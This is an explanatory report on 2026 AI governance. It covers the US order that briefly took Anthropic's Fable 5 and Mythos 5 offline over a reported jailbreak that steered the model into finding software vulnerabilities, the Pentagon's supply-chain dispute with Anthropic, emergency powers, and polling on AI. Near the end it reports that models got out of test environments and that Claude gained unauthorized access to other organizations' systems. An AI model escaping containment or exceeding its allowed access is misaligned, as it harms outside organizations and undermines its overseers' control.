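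The US government's order was about foreigners, but Anthropic had no way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. This appears to be the first time the US government has forced a commercial AI product offline, according to *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Stan, 2026).

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), released that evening, said that the letter did not specify the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a "jailbreak", a way of getting around a model's safeguards. The method amounted to asking Fable 5 to read a particular piece of software and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, it had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public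 models could find without a jailbreak.

Anthropic also pointed out that the US government had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before release. The government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers had worked with the company for thousands of hours in total, and none had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. The company conceded that someone would probably find one eventually. It relied on making jailbreaks narrow or hard to develop, and on monitoring for successful attacks.

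The government's reasons are harder to establish. Commerce had not published its letter by 15 June, when *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) summarized what was known. Another company had reported a jailbreak of Mythos that alarmed officials, although at least one security researcher who saw the work called it defensive research. *Reauthorized*, in the newsletter aicentral, attributes the report to researchers at Amazon. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and also builds competing models, so it had conflicting commercial interests.

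Hoefer mentions a second possible reason. According to a single-source report, officials feared that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might copy its abilities. Anthropic said nobody had raised this with the company. If the report was true, it would be a good argument for acting quickly, since waiting for a hearing might have taken too long.

Anthropic spent the next two weeks showing that the same technique produced comparable results on other models, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese company Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. Commerce withdrew the order on 30 June after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Fable 5 returned the next day.

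The comparison with other models doesn't show that the technique was harmless. Officials could have concluded that they should restrict the other American models too. Anthropic thought that standard would halt essentially all new releases. But if a Chinese model could do the same thing, keeping foreigners away from Fable 5 achieved little. This doesn't settle the question about China, and Commerce may have had undisclosed reasons for withdrawing the order.

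The Commerce Department took the model off the market three days after its release and reversed its decision 18 days later. Anthropic had to make its case to the same officials who had issued the order, without knowing exactly what they had decided or what standard it had to meet. The evaluation framework that Trump had ordered ten days earlier might have supplied a standard, but it was not due until August. A defender of the order could still say that the department corrected any mistake promptly, since most lawsuits take much longer.

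Personal relations may have mattered as well. During the talks Tom Brown, one of Anthropic's founders, replaced Dario Amodei as lead negotiator. Amodei had supported Kamala Harris in 2024 and had annoyed the administration with his views on safety. According to aicentral, several reports credited the change with turning a political confrontation into a technical review. If they are right, the result depended partly on who negotiated for Anthropic, though the technical evidence may have been enough without Brown. Hoefer worries more that each such decision becomes a precedent, and that together these precedents can start to work like a rule that nobody proposed or debated.

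### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic's other conflict with the administration began as a contract negotiation. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts the mostly undisputed history. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. That autumn, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

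Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI makes kinds of surveillance possible that existing law was not written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

The Pentagon did not want a supplier deciding which lawful operations it could carry out. Emil Michael, the official who led its side of the talks, said Anthropic's leaders had suggested that officers could phone for an exception when they needed one. A commander would hardly want to do that in the middle of an operation. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, argues more generally that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but that a supplier that forces depend on creates uncertainty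 if it keeps control over lawful military uses.

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to provide Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the whole government, or he might compel it to comply under the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on production for national defense. These threats conflicted, because the first implied that Anthropic was too dangerous to deal with and the second that the government needed it.

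After Anthropic refused, Trump told all federal agencies on 27 February to stop using its technology, and gave the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. Formal letters designating Anthropic a supply chain risk followed on 4 March, the first such designation of an American company, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026).

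The Pentagon had relied on two different statutes, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's actions on 26 March, and on 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had punished the company for criticizing it, which violated the First Amendment, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The statute in her case defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system, and it doesn't allow a ban on all of a company's dealings with military contractors.

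The government's own conduct counted heavily against it. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael told Amodei in an email about the contract, "I think we are very close here." In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos. The Pentagon's memo had warned of backdoors, but the government did not rebut Anthropic's evidence that the company cannot access or alter a model once the Pentagon is running it. Lin added that the Pentagon was free to buy AI from someone else.

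Her ruling did not end the ban, because it left the designation under the second statute in place. Michael announced afterwards that Anthropic was still a supply-chain risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling*.

The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused in April to suspend that designation. The court weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military technology during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one.

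National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the ruling depended heavily on the wording of the second statute, which covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority held that Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks, and that the company's motives are irrelevant. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges had "no reason to doubt" the company's "noble intentions", but thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Claude would refuse work the department considered necessary.

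On the free speech claim, Lin saw retaliation for criticism, while the majority in Washington saw a contract dispute and noted that the Pentagon had kept seeking Anthropic's business through years of the company's public advocacy. The two explanations are hard to separate because Anthropic refused the terms while publicly defending its refusal. But Lin had evidence beyond the timing, because the Pentagon's memo listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the company had become a greater risk.

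Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, warned that the majority's reading would let the government designate any contractor that enforces restrictions it dislikes, even lawful ones applied in good faith. For example, according to National Law Review, a software company that can cut off customers who don't pay could count as a supply-chain risk. Republican presidents nominated all three judges, Trump the two in the majority and George H. W. Bush the dissenter, so the split was not simply partisan.

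On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing, including by the full court, arguing that the ruling had turned a law aimed at hostile foreigners into one that covers every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to hear the case, because it had reversed rulings that had favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

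For now, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude and can forbid contractors to use it in Pentagon work. The ruling does not shut Anthropic out of the rest of the government. The ban has not crippled Anthropic, although the company had warned the court of cancellations worth hundreds of millions of dollars or more. By September investors reportedly valued it at over $900 billion. The judges mentioned this valuation when they doubted how much the label had hurt the company. A smaller developer might not have survived long enough to get a ruling.

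### Emergency powers and their abuse

A government that can stop a dangerous model within hours can use the same power to punish a company the president dislikes, and outsiders may be unable to tell which it has done. The administration disliked Anthropic and took unusual measures against it twice in four months. Hostility could explain those measures, but so could the unusual problems Anthropic posed. It had one of the most capable models for finding software flaws, and according to Hegseth, no other supplier had raised the same objections to military use.

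The Cato Institute, which supported Anthropic in court, wants Congress to limit this power before adding to it. Under its proposal, the law would name the one agency that may seek to shut down a model and state what the agency has to prove. The agency would have to persuade a judge first, with a faster procedure for emergencies, and the developer would not have to prove its model safe. Cato also wants the threshold for acting to be as objective as possible, and cites as an example a draft bill from Anthropic that defines a catastrophic risk as one that could materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage.

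Cato admits that wide discretion might be an efficient way to prevent an accident, and that its own safeguards would slow the government down. People who want stronger emergency powers can add that software can spread or attack within hours, and that officials may learn of a danger from secret intelligence they cannot quickly turn into a court filing. The D.C. Circuit accepted similar reasoning about speed when it held that Anthropic's right to respond after the designation was enough. Cato's threshold is also less objective than it looks, because somebody has to predict how many people would die, often from thin evidence about a new model.

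Anthropic thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". A company in its position benefits from predictable rules, especially ones it helped to draft, but that doesn't make the idea wrong.

American surveillance law has a rule that combines speed with review. In an emergency, the attorney general can approve wiretapping of a suspected foreign agent without a judge, but has to apply to a court within seven days. A similar rule for AI would let officials switch off a model at once, but the order would lapse unless a judge confirmed it. Under that rule, Commerce would have had to defend its June directive in writing, at least to the judge, by June 19th, 11 days before it dropped the directive. Anthropic could have made its case to a judge as well as to Commerce.

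How much a judge would help depends on the test the statute sets. Lin and the D.C. Circuit considered the same dispute and reached opposite results, largely because of a few words of statutory wording about adversaries and manipulation. A new law requiring officials to go to a judge before shutting down a model would also protect developers very little if officials could use existing powers instead. Commerce stopped Fable 5 with an export order, and the Pentagon banned Claude under procurement law.

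## What changes when political leaders change

The Trump administration used export and procurement laws against Anthropic that were already in force under Joe Biden, who never used them to take an American AI model offline. This may be because the two presidents differ, but their circumstances also differed, since no developer had a model as good at finding software flaws as Mythos 5 while Biden was in office. In most changes of leader, the leader's effect is similarly hard to separate from other causes, because elections and coups tend to happen when other things are changing too.

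### Leaders who died in office

A government often loses an election because of a recession, so growth may recover afterwards whoever wins. *Do Leaders Matter?* (Jones and Olken, 2005) avoids this problem by studying national leaders who died in office from natural causes or accidents, since the timing of such deaths has little to do with the economy. If growth changes more than usual after these deaths, the change of leader is the likely cause.

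They collected data on 1,108 leaders in 130 countries between 1945 and 2000, of whom 105 died in office. They excluded the 28 who were assassinated, because unrest can cause both an assassination and a slump. They had usable economic data for 57 of the rest. For each death, they compared average growth in the five years before with the five years after, excluding the year of the death.

Growth rises and falls anyway, so they needed to know how large a change to expect by chance. In the simplest version of their model, a country's annual growth has random variation with variance σ². If leaders make no difference, the change between two averages over T years then has a variance of 2σ²/T. Jones and Olken divided the square of each observed change by this expected variance and took the average, which they called J. It should be about 1 if leaders don't matter. It came to 1.31, and the excess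 over 1 gives the size of the effect:

θ = σ × √((J − 1) / T)

Here θ is how much a leader one standard deviation better than average adds to annual growth, assuming that a leader's quality is unrelated to the successor's. With σ at 6 percentage points and T at 5 years, θ is about 1.5 percentage points a year. Over five years, such a leader would make a country nearly 8% richer than an average leader would.

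Economic growth changed sharply after some leaders died. In Mozambique, it averaged −7.7% a year under Samora Machel, who nationalized private land, and 2.4% a year after he died in a plane crash in 1986. In other countries growth changed little, and across all 57 deaths it was about as likely to fall as to rise.

The effect came from autocracies. θ was 2.1 percentage points for the 29 autocrats in the sample, while the deaths of 22 democratic leaders had no detectable effect. Among autocrats, the effect was strong in countries without political parties and undetectable in countries that had them, although these groups contained only 9 and 15 leaders, respectively. Jones and Olken conclude that leaders matter most where institutions are too weak to restrain them.

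The result for democracies is only weak evidence about what happens when Trump replaces Biden, because it comes from deaths in office rather than elections. When a democratic leader dies, a deputy or colleague usually takes over, as Harry Truman did after Franklin Roosevelt. Jones and Olken point out that their test can miss an effect if successive leaders are alike, and a president usually has much more in common with the vice president than with an election opponent.

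Growth is also a demanding test of a leader's influence, since it depends on millions of decisions that no leader controls. Jones and Olken also found that inflation changed after the deaths of autocrats, but they found no persuasive evidence of changes in government spending, trade policy or armed conflict. They did not study technology policy. A ruler without an independent central bank can change monetary policy with little help, and an American president can similarly change parts of AI policy through executive orders and export licenses. If this analogy holds, leaders should matter more for those parts of AI policy than for anything that needs a statute.

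It is much harder to tell which leaders made a difference. In *Leader Value Added*, Easterly and Pennings (2020) estimated the effects of about 650 individual leaders on economic growth and could distinguish only around 45 of those effects from zero. Average growth during a leader's term was a less accurate estimate of the leader's effect than simply assuming the effect was zero. Autocrats were no more likely than democratic leaders to have a detectable effect, because growth in their countries was so erratic. By the same reasoning, an AI boom or an AI accident during a president's term is very weak evidence about the president's policy, and what the president signed or revoked is better evidence.

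### From Biden to Trump

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023. It required companies to tell the government when they were training a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, how they protected its weights, and what their safety tests had found. It also covered privacy, algorithmic discrimination and job disruption, according to AGORA's summary, *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*.

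The 2024 Republican platform called Biden's executive order on AI "dangerous" and promised to repeal it, according to The National's *US government AI oversight body removes word 'safety' from its name* (2026). Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, less than 15 months after Biden signed it. The order's reporting duty ended with it, because the Commerce Department had not finished a proposed rule that would have made the reports quarterly. This is the clearest case in which the election made the difference, because Kamala Harris had helped present Biden's AI policy to the world and would have been very unlikely to revoke the order.

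The Trump administration also abandoned the AI diffusion rule, which the Commerce Department had issued a week before Biden left office. Under the rule, close allies could buy advanced chips fairly freely, most other countries faced limits on quantity, and China and other countries under US arms embargoes remained shut out. The rule also restricted exports of the weights of the most advanced unpublished models. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with most of it, Commerce announced that it would rescind the rule. That July, Trump signed the White House's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack, Executive Order 14320* (2025), which supports the sale of complete packages of American AI technology abroad. Trump made the change from rationing exports to promoting them, though a Democratic president might also have loosened the limits, since Nvidia and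 some allied governments had objected to them.

Policy on chip sales to China changed less at first. Trump's first administration had pressed the Netherlands to keep ASML's most advanced machines out of China, Biden added broad chip controls in October 2022, and Trump kept most of these when he returned. He then began to bargain over individual chips. In April 2025 his administration stopped sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with Biden's rules, and that summer it allowed them again in return for 15% of the revenue. In December he agreed to sales of the more powerful H200, which Biden's rules had blocked. The interim rule of November 2026, on Chinese developers that rent computing power in other countries, addressed one of the problems the diffusion rule was supposed to solve.

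Biden's administration also founded the AI Safety Institute, which tests frontier models by agreement with their developers. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026). The name of an associated group of more than 280 companies, universities and other organizations also no longer includes the word "safety".

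The work seems to have changed less than the names. In mid-2026 the center was still the federal body responsible for evaluating frontier models, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members*, and the associated group still had a team on chemical and biological security. National Law Review reports that in the spring of that year the center was making new voluntary agreements with developers to test for national security risks. The quality of the work is harder to judge. The group had never published records of its meetings or achievements, as FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* notes, and WilmerHale expects the new Congress to ask whether changes in leadership and staff have weakened the center.

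The new priorities in Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 were faster innovation, more data centers and more exports. But the plan kept part of Biden's approach by recommending that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the AI Safety Institute, evaluate frontier models for national security risks. The two presidents' data center policies were also closer than their language suggested. In his last week in office, Biden ordered agencies to offer federal land for data centers. Trump replaced that order with his own, which also offered federal land.

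The last column of this table is a judgment about what Harris would probably have done, based on Biden's policies.

| Policy | After January 2025 | If Harris had won |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting duty for large models | Reversed at once | Kept, perhaps with a finished rule |
| Limits on chip sales to most countries | Reversed within four months | Kept in some form, probably looser |
| Chip controls on China | Survived, but with approval for the H200 | Kept, probably without the H200 sales |
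| Government testing of frontier models | Survived under new names | Kept |
| Federal land for data centers | Survived under a new order | Kept, with more conditions on clean energy |
| Federal promotion of AI exports | New | Less likely, or on a smaller scale |

### How policy moved under Trump

Previews of Anthropic's Mythos had shown how quickly AI might find and exploit software flaws. In early May 2026, about 15 months after Trump revoked Biden's order, his administration discussed a stricter policy that would require government clearance before companies could release certain frontier models, according to National Law Review. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, compared the idea to the Food and Drug Administration's review of new medicines.

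The draft that reached Trump later that month was voluntary. It would have let developers give the government access to their most capable models up to 90 days before sharing them with other partners. The White House had already invited company heads to the signing when it called off the event. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) describes an overnight campaign against the draft by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, Trump's former chief adviser on AI. Trump said he did not want a "blocker" in the way of America's lead over China. On 2 June he signed a nearly identical order that shortened the early-access period from 90 days to 30.

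The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gives the leading role to the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks. Agencies develop a classified test of AI models' skill at cyber operations, and the NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Developers of these models can then give officials early access and work with them to choose which trusted partners get the model next. Under the order, nothing in this part authorizes a compulsory license or permit.

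PPC Land calls the logic "structurally identical" to that of Biden's review, since in both cases the government sees powerful models before the public does. But Biden's order compelled companies to report and covered several dangers, including biological weapons, while Trump's lets them decline and covers only cyber abilities. Still, officials may learn more from 30 days with the model itself than from a company's written report.

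Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the order. So did Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, though he said the administration was redoing something it had "hastily dismantled in its first year", as Newsday reports. Bernie Sanders thought it did almost nothing to protect Americans, while Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, feared that officials would use such an open-ended order to gain control over other aspects of AI, including content. Ten days later the Commerce Department forced Fable 5 offline with an export order, so developers had reason to take officials' concerns seriously even where cooperation was voluntary.

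Outsiders can't easily tell how well the system works. According to aicentral, the order's first deadlines passed without any public announcement that agencies had met them. In September a group of advocates asked Trump to publish the framework for reviewing models. In their letter, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), they welcomed his efforts on safety but objected to a confidential process.

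Trump also issued a national security memorandum on AI on 6 June. In *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, Klare (2026) sees a more cautious attitude in both documents, after a period when companies were relatively free to act as they chose. Both also claim to speed up AI adoption.

Trump then signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Musk's AI company. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes its four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models' abilities and alignment (whether a model does what its developers intend) during training and use. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, and an outside auditor should check it again. A committee of independent board members should receive all the reports and make sure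 the company fixes any problems.

A company that follows the accord will find it harder to ignore its own safety staff. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that there is no official auditor or common testing method. A company might therefore choose a lenient auditor. The accord leaves open the possibility that its measures should eventually become law. Trump calls it morally binding, but for now no agency can penalize a company that breaks it.

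On the same day, Trump ordered agencies to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" and to propose a federal definition of the new term within 60 days. Researchers use "superintelligence" much more narrowly, so a bill to ban superintelligence and a federal document about "super intelligence" may refer to quite different systems.

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's work on AI. Its leaders are Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Emil Michael, who had led the Pentagon's talks with Anthropic; and the heads of the Federal Trade Commission and the federal personnel office. It will consult AI companies, consumers and religious organizations, among others, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Cybernews' *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force" to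 ensure America dominates in AI* reports that the Force has 120 days to assess the risks and opportunities of AI and recommend government action. If the 120 days began with the announcement, the report is due on 1 February 2027, shortly after the new Congress meets. The Force will also review how companies report hacks and other incidents, but its charter calls for improvements under existing powers, so it is less likely to request new laws.

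### Why the administration changed course

New capabilities best explain the June order. Officials started discussing pre-release reviews soon after the Mythos previews, and the order's test covers the kind of ability that had alarmed them. If Trump had mainly wanted to please voters, he would probably have included something about jobs, children or electricity bills.

Incidents had more to do with the accord. By late September, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all disclosed cases in which their models got out of test environments, and Anthropic alone had reported four in which Claude gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. Business Standard notes that the accord calls on companies to prevent hacking and other unintended access by their models. This seems to be a response to those disclosures.

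Changes among Trump's advisers are harder to assess. Sacks, a venture capitalist, was this presidency's first AI czar, and Clayton, an intelligence chief, is the second. The change may have made security a higher priority, or Trump may equally have picked Clayton because he already saw AI as a security matter. Sacks also helped stop the May signing after he had given up the job, so advisers can keep influence without the title. Clayton doesn't oppose moving fast, and told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high."

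Public pressure probably played some part in the timing of the accord, which came five weeks before the midterms. Voters were worried about data centers and about AI agents that had broken into companies' systems. Company leaders had also been calling for a slowdown that month, so it is hard to separate their influence from that of voters. Trump repeatedly called warnings about AI a "hoax" and blamed "negative forces" for them, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. A president trying to follow public opinion would not normally talk like that. But a voluntary accord is an easy way to look responsive, and he could have wanted the credit without sharing voters' concern.

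These pressures would have reached a President Harris too, and she would probably have responded to them. The events of 2026 changed Trump's mind about whether the government should examine frontier models, but he still opposed general legal duties for developers, and in December AP still described him as encouraging the industry to police itself. He has been willing to coerce individual companies, as he did with Anthropic. Harris would have inherited a compulsory reporting system, and strengthening it would have been easier for her than restoring it would be for Trump. The choice of president may therefore have less effect on whether the federal government reacts to a dangerous model than on whether the same binding rules apply to every developer.

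### Britain, the European Union and China

Britain also changed government in July 2024, when Labour under Keir Starmer replaced the Conservatives under Rishi Sunak. Sunak had hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI. He founded the world's first AI safety institute but said he would not rush to regulate. Labour had promised in its manifesto to introduce binding regulation for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models.

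After the British election, the new government changed less than it had promised. It kept Sunak's institute, renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and put off the promised frontier AI bill. The government's September 2026 update on its AI work still listed no such bill. British newspapers reported in early 2025 that ministers were delaying it partly to stay close to the Trump administration. If so, the American election may have affected British AI policy more than the British election did.

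Trump kept his campaign promise on AI within hours of taking office, while Labour had not kept its own after two years in government, even with a large majority in the House of Commons. This must be partly because Trump only had to revoke an order, whereas Labour had to write and pass a law. It is easier for a government to remove rules than to create them, at least where the old rules rest on an executive order.

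Rules set by legislation are harder to remove. The European Union's AI Act, for example, came into force in August 2024, just after elections moved the European Parliament to the right, and Germany and several other member states have since changed governments. None of the new leaders could repeal the law alone, because the European Commission has to propose any change, and both the Parliament and a large majority of national governments normally have to approve it.

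EU lawmakers agreed to delay parts of the AI Act. The 2026 Omnibus, a package of amendments, moved the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI in products such as medical devices to August 2028. The technical standards that companies needed were late, and businesses and the US government had complained about the burden. Many European politicians had also become more worried about Europe's economy falling behind. Ursula von der Leyen led the Commission both when it proposed the law in 2021 and when it proposed the delay in 2025, so a change of Commission president cannot explain the delay. The duties that matter most for AGI, those for developers of general-purpose models, had already begun to apply in August 2025.

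China's AI policy has changed repeatedly under Xi Jinping, who has led the country since 2012. In April 2023 regulators published draft rules for generative AI that would have made companies responsible for the truth and accuracy of their training data. Companies and Chinese legal scholars objected that nobody could meet this standard. The final rules, published three months later, required companies only to take effective measures to improve the data, and exempted systems that companies do not offer to the public.

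Experts also speak directly to the top leaders. The Politburo, the party's leading body of about two dozen people, holds regular study sessions where a specialist lectures. The computer scientist Gao Wen spoke to it about AI in 2018, and the engineer Zheng Nanning did so in 2025. After Zheng's lecture, Xi called for systems to give early warning of AI risks and respond to emergencies, and for faster progress in chips and software. It is hard to tell whether the lecturers persuade the leaders or the leaders invite people who already agree with them.

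The stability of China's leadership since 2012 is also weak evidence of what a successor would do. A ruling party can restrain its leader, and Jones and Olken found no effect of leaders on growth among autocrats in countries with parties. Yet Mao's China is one of their most striking examples. Growth averaged 1.7% a year while he ruled and 5.9% afterwards, although the same party stayed in power. Xi has weakened some of the restraints the party adopted after Mao, including the two-term limit on the presidency, which the legislature abolished in 2018. His departure could therefore change Chinese AI policy more than an election changes policy in Britain.

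## What the public thinks about AI, and how firmly

Voters can use an election to change AI policy only if they have views about AI and give those views some weight. Polls since 2023 have shown that most Americans want AI companies to slow down and the government to regulate them. It is far less certain that many of them want this enough to vote for a politician they otherwise dislike.

### Pace, regulation and superintelligence

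Before most people had used a chatbot, American opinion of AI was mildly favorable. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults in June 2018 for *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019), and 41% supported developing AI while 22% opposed it. Only 31% supported developing machines that could do almost all economically relevant work better than the typical person, while 27% were opposed and a large share took neither side.

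In July 2023, eight months after ChatGPT came out, 72% of voters in a YouGov poll preferred to slow AI development down and 8% preferred to speed it up, according to Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023). YouGov ran the poll for the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, a think tank that favors caution, which is a reason to check whether other polls found the same.

Three pollsters without such an interest found it in 2026, when they asked whether AI was moving too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace. Their results are in Fox News' *Too Fast, Too Unchecked?* (2026), Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) and, for the AP-NORC poll, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026).

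| Pollster | Date | Sample | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News | 23–26 January 2026 | 1,005 registered voters | 6 in 10 | 3 in 10 | 6% | Not reported |
| Pew Research Center | 17–23 February 2026 | 5,119 adults | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% |
| AP-NORC (Labow) | 24–28 September 2026 | 2,140 adults | 64% | 27% | 8% | Not reported |

In Pew's survey, 16% were not sure, while nearly everyone in the AP-NORC poll picked one of the three answers. Yet almost the same share said "too fast" in both. When people without a firm view have to choose, most seem to pick one of the other two answers, which suggests that the majority for "too fast" is fairly solid.

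Majorities also support regulation when the question mentions a drawback. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 86% of adults wanted to require AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% were opposed. When asked what American AI companies should do, 30% said they should stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and 47% said they should slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also reports that Americans want to slow development but not stop it.

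This agreement doesn't extend to who should regulate AI. Two-thirds of Pew's respondents had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and nearly three-quarters of Quinnipiac's had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports that in December 2025, 28% of voters thought the tech industry should oversee AI, while 26% chose state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. A politician who promises "guardrails" can therefore win broad support and then lose much of it by naming the agency that would regulate AI.

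Few surveys ask about superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, paid for and published one of the best known, Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), which surveyed 2,000 adults in September and October 2025. The institute wants superintelligence prohibited until scientists broadly agree on how to build it safely. By its account, 64% wanted no superhuman AI until developers had proved it safe and controllable, or wanted none ever, while 5% supported fast development without regulation. Because the 64% includes people who would accept a superintelligence proved safe, the share who want a permanent ban, as Bernie Sanders does, must be smaller. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026), published days before the midterms, reported that over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI.

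People are also more negative about AI's effect on society than about its effect on themselves. In an ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll from October 2026, 57% of adults thought AI was bad for society, but 50% thought it was good for them personally, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Young adults use chatbots more than older people do, yet 48% of those under 30 told Pew that AI would harm society over the next 20 years, compared with 37% of those over 50. But in a Fox News poll from May 2026, young adults were 15 points less likely than voters over 65 to say regulation was urgent. That poll surveyed about 1,000 people, so its subgroups are small, but a gap that large is probably not all noise.

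### Data centers

Opposition to data centers is strongest when they might be built nearby. In a Quinnipiac poll of voters, 85% of Democrats, 76% of independents and 55% of Republicans opposed an AI data center in their own community, as WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026) reports. About two-thirds of adults in the ABC poll opposed new data centers anywhere in the country, and a larger share opposed them near where they live.

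A Reuters/Ipsos poll in early October asked about limits on data center construction in general rather than a particular building. Support was lower, at 56% of voters and 43% of Republicans, according to *對AI疑慮升高？* (2026), a report from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. So some Republicans who don't want a data center next door apparently don't want the government to restrict construction either.

These answers are weak evidence of how people feel about AGI. Tim Malloy, Quinnipiac's polling analyst, attributed the opposition to worries about the environment, noise and energy consumption, which people might also have about a steel mill. Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, found that the most appealing approach to building more data centers was to protect consumers from high costs and environmental damage. If that is right, a developer that pays for its own power could win over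 some opponents without changing the models it trains.

### Why strict rules may win few votes

In most polls, people can ask for strict AI rules without giving anything up. In an election, they have one vote to cover AI, prices, immigration, abortion and everything else, and most of them already prefer one party. AI affects that vote only if the voter cares about it and sees a difference between the candidates on it.

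The second condition often fails. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more to handle AI and 21% trusted the Republicans more, while 39% said neither party could do a good job. Someone in that 39% may care a great deal about AI and still have no reason to base their vote on it.

How much people care is harder to measure than which side they take. Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026) reports that 77% of 1,002 voters polled in May called federal action extremely or very urgent. But Fox News asked about AI by itself, and people can find many issues urgent at once. Asking about hypothetical candidates isn't much better. About 7 in 10 voters told Quinnipiac they would lean towards a candidate who wanted guardrails over one who wanted to go full speed ahead, but Quinnipiac gave neither candidate a party or a position on any other issue.

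In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 84% of voters saw AI as a threat to American workers, and 60% said the same of illegal immigration, according to CNA's *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously*. Voters may still care more about immigration, because they have other reasons to care about it and because a threat most of them acknowledge may rank low when they choose a candidate.

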